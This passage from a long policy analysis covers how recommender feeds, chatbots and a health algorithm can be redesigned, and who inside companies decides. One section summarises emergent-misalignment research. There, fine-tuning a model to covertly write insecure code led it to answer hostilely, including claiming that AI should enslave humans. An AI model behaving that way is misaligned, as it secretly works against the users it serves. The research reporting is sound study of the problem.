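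Shared data can also spoil an A/B test. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests that some companies train the models for both versions on one log, though it describes this as informed speculation. If 5% of users get a new ranking, 95% of the log comes from the old one, so the new ranking's model mostly learns how people behave in the old feed. Separate logs would avoid this, but the new model would then have a nineteenth as much data as the old one.

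### Measuring a slow harm

A company can count clicks within seconds. To find out whether its feed makes people more hostile, it has to ask them, probably after many months, and their answers will vary widely for reasons unrelated to the feed. A standard approximation gives the number of people it needs in each group:

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a change of 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, n is 16 × 25² / 2² = 2,500 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting a change of 1 point takes 10,000 people per group.

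The formula helps explain why experiments on polarisation have been inconclusive. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.48 points and had a standard deviation of about 35. A simple comparison would need roughly 8,900 people per group to detect that change reliably, but the experiment had 9,386 people in total.

A large platform can easily survey this many people. If one user in five responds, Lantern's developer would need to invite 12,500 people per group to detect a 2-point difference, or 25,000 of its 40 million users. If it surveys the same people before and after the change, and their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, from 2,500 to 900 respondents per group.

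Running an experiment for long enough is harder. X changed the weight of "not interested" four times in less than four months, so the ranking would change during a year-long experiment on its feed. The usual solution is a long-term holdout, a group of users who don't receive certain changes, like TikTok's reported control group. Staff have to maintain an old version alongside the new one, which is inconvenient but feasible.

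A holdout can't show how authors would respond if the whole platform changed. To measure that, a company has to give entire regions different rankings. People in the same region tend to resemble each other, so each extra answer from a region adds less information. With 500 answers per region and a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same region, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Each group then needs about 15,000 people instead of 2,500, spread over 30 regions. A large country has enough regions for this, but the test might be impossible in a small one.

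A developer could save time by finding an early sign that predicts the slow harm, such as the share of hostile posts in people's feeds. The developer should periodically check the prediction against surveys, because it may become less accurate once the developer uses that sign to rank posts and people learn which posts rank higher.

### People adapt to the new objective

BuzzFeed and several European parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking had changed what they published. A redesigned ranking would also change what people publish, sometimes in unintended ways.

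X's treatment of replies shows how this can continue for months. In August, X counted a predicted reply ten times as much as a like, or forty times as much if the post was original and the viewer and author followed each other. This gave authors a good reason to write posts that solicited replies. X added its labels for such posts in November and began checking them while building the feed in early December, according to Mick. Its separate spam labels for hasty replies could also apply to people answering replies to their own posts, so X rewrote the rule to exempt them.

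If reports lower a post's score, users can also organise to report an opponent's posts. X tries to prevent this by counting a negative reaction for ranking only when the post appeared in the user's home feed, so reporting a post through a link from a group chat should not lower its score.

Developers often keep what their ranking rewards secret to prevent gaming, which conflicts with their duty to disclose it. Mick ends each reading of X's code with a list of things the algorithm "likes" and "doesn't like", which helps spammers as much as the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted this risk when Twitter first published its code in 2023.

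A better defence is to keep one measurement out of the objective. Suppose a feed ranks posts partly by a model's estimate of how constructive they are, and people separately rate a random sample of posts each month. If the model's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while the human ratings stay the same, writers are probably learning which phrases the model scores highly. The developer can then retrain the model on the posts it overrated. The developer will have to keep doing this, as email providers do with spam filters, which most people still consider useful even though spam persists.

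### Side effects of training a chatbot further

A chatbot's developer usually changes its behaviour by training it further on new examples or rewards. This adjusts internal numbers that also produce the rest of its behaviour, so a change meant for one behaviour can affect many others. Training five models to sound warmer, for example, also made them less accurate. In GPT-4o, a change to one reward signal may have weakened the others.

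Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a more dramatic case in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

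The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. The wider effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something more general than a way of writing code, perhaps a tendency to act against the user.

A company trying to make a chatbot less flattering would not train it on sabotage, so a redesign is unlikely to go wrong this badly. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason to test much more than the behaviour they meant to change. The damage is sometimes easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI restored good behaviour by training such models on a few hundred harmless examples. They also found internal patterns that predicted the problem and could serve as an early warning.

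Knowledge is hard to remove reliably from a trained model. Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as a private document or instructions for a weapon. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models trained with methods meant to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the models' internal numbers less precisely, which companies routinely do to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

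Leaving the material out from the beginning is more effective. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Their models still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, and the filtering caused no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. But a developer that discovers a problem after release would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. The models could also still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a conversation.

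Unlearning is poorly suited to most social harms. Flattery, for example, does not come from a set of documents that a developer could delete, and a chatbot that had never read any flattery would not recognise it. To reduce flattery, the developer has to change what it rewards and check the result, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance in October 2025.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Changing what a model predicts can be a fairly simple redesign. A well-known example involves an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as visits from specially trained nurses. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

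In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for about 50,000 patients at one hospital. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme therefore had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers estimated that choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the share of Black patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

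The cost predictions were reasonably accurate, but the developer had chosen the wrong target, much as a feed's developer does when it treats replies as a sign of value. To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table compares the top 3% of patients under two of these models.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Share of all costs |
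|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group and increased the amount of illness in it by about 40%, without changing its size. The group also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

The researchers took their findings to the company that made the algorithm, which confirmed them in a national set of 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that set had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the company then tested a combined prediction of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

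New York's regulators wrote to the parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of the paper's publication. A 2024 federal rule went further by requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools, starting in May 2025. It is unclear how many hospitals switched to a corrected version. A redesign that works in a test has no effect until customers install it, which is less of a problem for a feed that its developer runs itself.

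This redesign avoided most of the obstacles that feeds face. The hospital already had records of illness, so nobody had to run a long survey. The results came within a year, and patients could hardly change their behaviour to get a higher score. The new target was much closer to the programme's purpose, but it still isn't perfect, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, and people with poor access to care will have more undiagnosed illness.

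### How hard X's feed is to change

X's code is the best public test of the claim that a modern feed is too complicated to redesign. In its overview of the code, X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relies on one transformer. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued that X's political slant no longer needed to appear in the code, because the model could learn that anger keeps people on the platform.

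The August release showed that people still set the weights by hand, which weakens this argument but does not refute it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, each with a weight in a settings file. The system then applies several more hand-set adjustments, such as multiplying a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves (quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Outsiders still can't confirm that the public code is exactly what X uses.

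X often changes these weights, and the changes are easy to misread. Between August and December, it raised the penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72 and the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. So although the new penalty looks stricter, it fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Because the order of posts depends on the weights' relative sizes, a regulator that ordered X to change one weight would have to watch the others too.

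X has also written a rule called "negativity" but left it switched off. According to Mick, the rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many clicks on its link. X may have good reason not to use it, since a flood warning could also meet these conditions. Still, X could hardly argue that it lacks the technical means to penalise such posts.

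Lowering the reply weight reduces the influence of thank-yous and insults alike, because the setting doesn't distinguish between them. To treat them differently, X would need a model that predicts the kind of reply, and examples to train it. That takes more work than changing a weight, but the light heads at YouTube suggest that engineers can test a new prediction within days once they have built the right tools.

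Some newer recommenders have fewer settings. Older systems pass posts through separate stages, each with its own objective, and *TGR* (2026) argues that these objectives often conflict. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes how engineers kept patching one stage and causing problems in another. OneRec replaces the stages with a single model. To pursue a new aim, its developers add a reward and train the model further by reinforcement learning. They present this as more convenient than patching, and it also lets a new objective shape the whole system. But it probably makes feeds more like chatbots, whose developers can't be sure what else a new reward will change.

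| System | Where the objective lies | How the developer changes it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Weights in a settings file | Edits a number | One weight changed four times in under four months |
| YouTube's feed | Predictions and the stage that combines them | Adds a prediction and retrains the later stage | Days per test with light heads, several weeks without |
| OneRec | Rewards used in training | Adds a reward and trains further | Not reported |
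| ChatGPT | Reward signals and examples used in training | Trains the model further and tests it | About two months between the August and October 2025 versions |

In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) infer from Meta's settlement with the states that feeds are far easier to change than companies had suggested. The settlement is weak evidence for this, because most of its terms are patches. MySky, the tool their article introduces, is better evidence because it lets anyone with an account on the social network Bluesky see and change how their feed ranks posts. A small team could build it because Bluesky is open to outside developers. But a tool used by volunteers can't show how the same ranking would affect a platform with a billion users.

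Changing a ranking is therefore often quick, while finding out whether the change reduces a social harm can take a year or more. That can be a reason to introduce a change gradually and test it for a long time, but not to leave a harmful weight alone when a trial would take little work and be easy to reverse. Facebook's staff were reporting harmful effects of its ranking by late 2018, and the company set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in autumn 2020. Editing that number took almost no engineering, so something else must explain most of the two-year gap.

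## Who decides on a redesign inside a company

Facebook's delay in changing how it handled the angry reaction had more to do with who had to approve the change and what they measured than with engineering. In a large technology company, the staff who find a harm usually don't control the system that causes it, which is run by people with other goals. So a fix can fail even if everyone involved would like the harm to stop.

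### From a finding to a launch

Companies differ in the details, but at Lantern, the imaginary feed, a proposal to lower the reply weight might go through five steps:

1. A safety team finds that the ranking makes users more hostile and proposes the lower weight.
2. The ranking team, which owns the model, has to agree to a test. Its own goal is to increase time in the app by 1% each quarter.
3. The company runs an A/B test for two weeks.
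4. Staff compare the results with the metrics that normally decide a launch. Time in the app has fallen by 3%. Warmth towards opponents is not on the list, because it takes a year to measure.
5. If the two teams still disagree, an executive decides.

The fix would cancel nine months of the ranking team's growth, so that team has good reason to resist it. The executive then has to compare a precisely known loss with a benefit nobody has measured yet.

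*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, so two weeks is a realistic length for a test of a redesign. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Staff need standard metrics to get through that many. But the participants said that test results are only one of several inputs into a launch decision, so an executive can accept a loss of engagement for a good reason.

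### A setting that took five years

A dispute at Instagram shows how one team's metrics can delay a change that is easy to build. Staff wanted new teenage accounts to be private by default. This would have been a patch rather than a redesign, because it would not have changed the ranking.

Most of the details come from a brief that lawyers suing Meta filed in November 2025. The lawyers allege that Meta considered making teenagers' accounts private in 2019 but decided against it after finding that it would "likely smash engagement", according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*. By 2020 the growth team had estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million teenage users if it made the change, according to a summary by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025). But staff also estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions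 a day in direct messages. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* reports that virtually every team except growth pressed for it. In March 2021 Meta launched a narrower version for new users under 16. It did not make teenagers' accounts private more generally until September 2024.

These are one side's claims, based on documents it selected. But Anchorage Daily News (2023) had already reported that growth leaders opposed the setting because it would hurt the platform's metrics. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out that in 2021 the company also stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. That was a real protection, but it doesn't explain why the broader setting took three more years.

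Executives can also limit how much safety measures may cost. Reuters reports from 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describe internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertisements. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta replied that this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

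According to the same documents, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue in late 2024. The team was then "asked to pause" after what a document calls "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. Even on Meta's account, the company ended an effective arrangement before it had an equally effective replacement.

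### What people doing this work report

Researchers have interviewed people who do such work, often called "responsible AI", since about 2019. Rakova, Yang and colleagues, in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered them. Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), found that ethics workers had to rely on personal influence because they had little formal authority. Their companies prioritized products and performance metrics, and the workers often took a high personal risk by pressing for changes.

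Companies are now better organised to test AI systems for unfair results, but who has authority over a redesign is still unsettled. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, this testing often depended on a few motivated individuals. Since 2023, more companies have had dedicated staff and routine tests. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and several describe resistance from leaders when it costs money or delays a launch. The problem seems to be worse at start-ups, which have less time and money.

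The many studies share some weaknesses. Most rely on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only nine include participants from Asia. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also be unusually frustrated with their employers. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, so the literature describes obstacles much better than it shows how to remove them.

Product managers coordinate the people building a product. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in related jobs in several countries. All the participants used generative AI at work. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors, not as making independent ethical decisions, although their role might seem to let them stop a harmful release. One trusted that colleagues had already approved whatever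 reached him. Another said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looked like, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. Only 14% had tested a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Smith and colleagues write that a company policy on generative AI makes such testing 14 times more likely, but their figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. If 5% of people without a policy did this testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of people with a policy did it, which is about 8.5 times the share. The policy also may not be the cause, since a company that cares about safety will probably have both the policy and the tests.

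Better paperwork is unlikely to be enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study inside one organisation that began as an attempt to improve templates, checklists and audits. The researchers found that the more pressing problem was that project teams felt little connection to the process and resisted it.

### Political content, reduced and restored

Even a fix that gets through all these steps can be undone. Meta spent 17 months testing lower weights for comments and shares to reduce political content on Facebook, then introduced them worldwide for political posts in July 2022. During the tests, Stepanov and Gupta reported that participants said they saw less content they did not find valuable.

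On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the general reduction. According to The Washington Times (2025), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said Instagram and Threads would recommend political posts again because many people wanted them and because it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around what was political. Meta also says in *Our Approach to Political Content* that it does not want to get between people and posts they may find valuable.

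The second reason is fairly strong. A post about school meals or a footballer's protest may or may not be political, and a company that gets this wrong will hide things people want to see. But Meta would not have needed to define politics if it had lowered the weight of comments and shares for all posts instead of limiting the redesign to one topic. The first reason is harder to check. In 2021 Meta said people wanted less politics in their feeds. Opinions may have changed, or different people may have been complaining, but Meta's public log of the change contains no test results for the reversal.

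Critics suspected a political motive. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, saw the wider package, which also ended US fact-checking, as a sign that Meta was repositioning itself for the new presidency. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, argues that the algorithm change was the least clear part of the package and probably the most important. Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, feared that it would also undo protections in countries at risk of violence.

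In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (2025), David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised Meta's package for supporting freer expression. The digital rights group EFF (2025) generally supported reducing restrictions but hoped Meta would do so uniformly, not just for prominent American political topics.

The early results give the critics some support. Talaga and colleagues estimate that average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193 around the time of the reversal, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Their data end five weeks after the announcement and cannot separate the announcement's effect from that of a turbulent change of government.

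The worldwide redesign lasted only two and a half years, and nobody outside Meta could keep it in place. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the January package in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* as announced "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". But the Board could only recommend that Meta assess the effects on human rights.

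### Ways to protect a fix

Companies already use metrics that must not get worse, usually called guardrails. Spotify's method, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), requires a new version to improve at least one chosen metric without making the others unacceptably worse. A company that runs a feed could add a measure of hostility to its guardrails.

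A rule against statistically significant harm can miss real harm. Suppose Lantern tests a ranking that lowers warmth by 2 points, with 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25. The test would detect the fall only about 20% of the time, so the rule would usually let the ranking through. Requiring evidence that any fall is smaller than, say, half a point would be safer. The company also chooses what a guardrail protects. Meta's 0.15% limit was a guardrail too, but it protected revenue against the safety team's actions.

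Long-running comparison groups have better evidence behind them. Sigerson and colleagues collected cases in which the early result of a change to quality was misleading:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a test group | More activity after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after 3 months |
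| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |

In each case, a company that looked only at the early result would have judged the lower-quality version better for its own business. Such reversals are rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and many safety fixes change content quality. A long test can therefore keep a company from rejecting a fix that only appears to hurt the business. It won't help a fix that permanently reduces engagement, and it doesn't measure hostility unless the company also surveys people.

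Long tests can also reveal unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a campaign to promote social good made a platform more engaging, because the recommender learned from how people responded.

Setting a threshold before the test would make it harder to change the standard afterwards. In 2020, Zuckerberg required that a fix involve no "material" loss of interactions, but gave no number. A company could instead agree to launch if warmth rises by at least 1 point and time falls by no more than 5%. Meta has set numerical targets for a harm before. According to documents described by Reuters, it estimated that scams and other banned ads had brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue and aimed to reduce that share to 7.3% within a year, though it later called the estimate too high. Meta could hardly have met that target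 within the 0.15% limit on lost revenue unless other ads replaced most of the loss, so a threshold is of little use if it conflicts with another rule.

A safety team with a veto could have stopped OpenAI's flattering update, which went ahead despite some testers' unease. But a veto only stops launches, so it would not have helped with Facebook's 2018 ranking once that was running. To cover such cases, approval of a ranking would have to expire, perhaps every two years, so that someone had to defend it again. This proposal has little evidence behind it, and a safety team that is blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits might block too much.

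Outside auditors can check whether a promised fix works, and European law already requires them for the largest platforms. Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* cites an independent audit of 47 safety features that Instagram had promoted for teenagers. The audit found that fewer than one in five worked as described. An auditor who can publish such results puts pressure on a company but cannot force it to launch a fix.

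Staff who report harms need protection too, since most public knowledge of Facebook's ranking came from a leak. But protection from dismissal does not help researchers who were never allowed to collect the evidence. Cayce Savage, who was Meta's only specialist researcher on young people's use of virtual reality, told the Senate that the company's lawyers never let her study children under 13, although she was working on a plan to lower the minimum age to 10 (Savage, 2025). Her former colleague Jason Sattizahn accused Meta of burying evidence of users' bad experiences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). These are two critics' accounts, and a company could answer such accusations by keeping a list of the studies its staff proposed and its reasons for refusing any of them.

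### The case for product leaders

Companies have good reason to leave the final decision with the people who run the product, who have to consider all its effects, while a safety team may see only the harm it was hired to reduce. When Facebook tested demoting political posts more heavily, engagement with established outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60% and less trustworthy outlets gained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Zuckerberg ended the plan in June 2022. The damage might have lasted longer if the team behind the plan could have vetoed changes to its own work.

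A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. If five committees can each block a change, the problem of many hands gets worse. Inserra argues that a private company should be free to moderate its platform as it sees fit, which at least keeps governments from choosing what people read.

These arguments support letting product leaders decide, but not in private or based on engagement alone. Product leaders are often also responsible for revenue, so they will tend to overestimate the cost of a fix and underestimate the harm. One sensible compromise is to require leaders to put any rejection of a redesign in writing, with the test results attached, and to let the safety team appeal to the company's board. Companies may resist this because internal documents about known harms helped New Mexico win its case against Meta. A law would probably have to require these written records,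 because otherwise the most careful companies would take on a legal risk that their rivals could avoid by writing nothing down.
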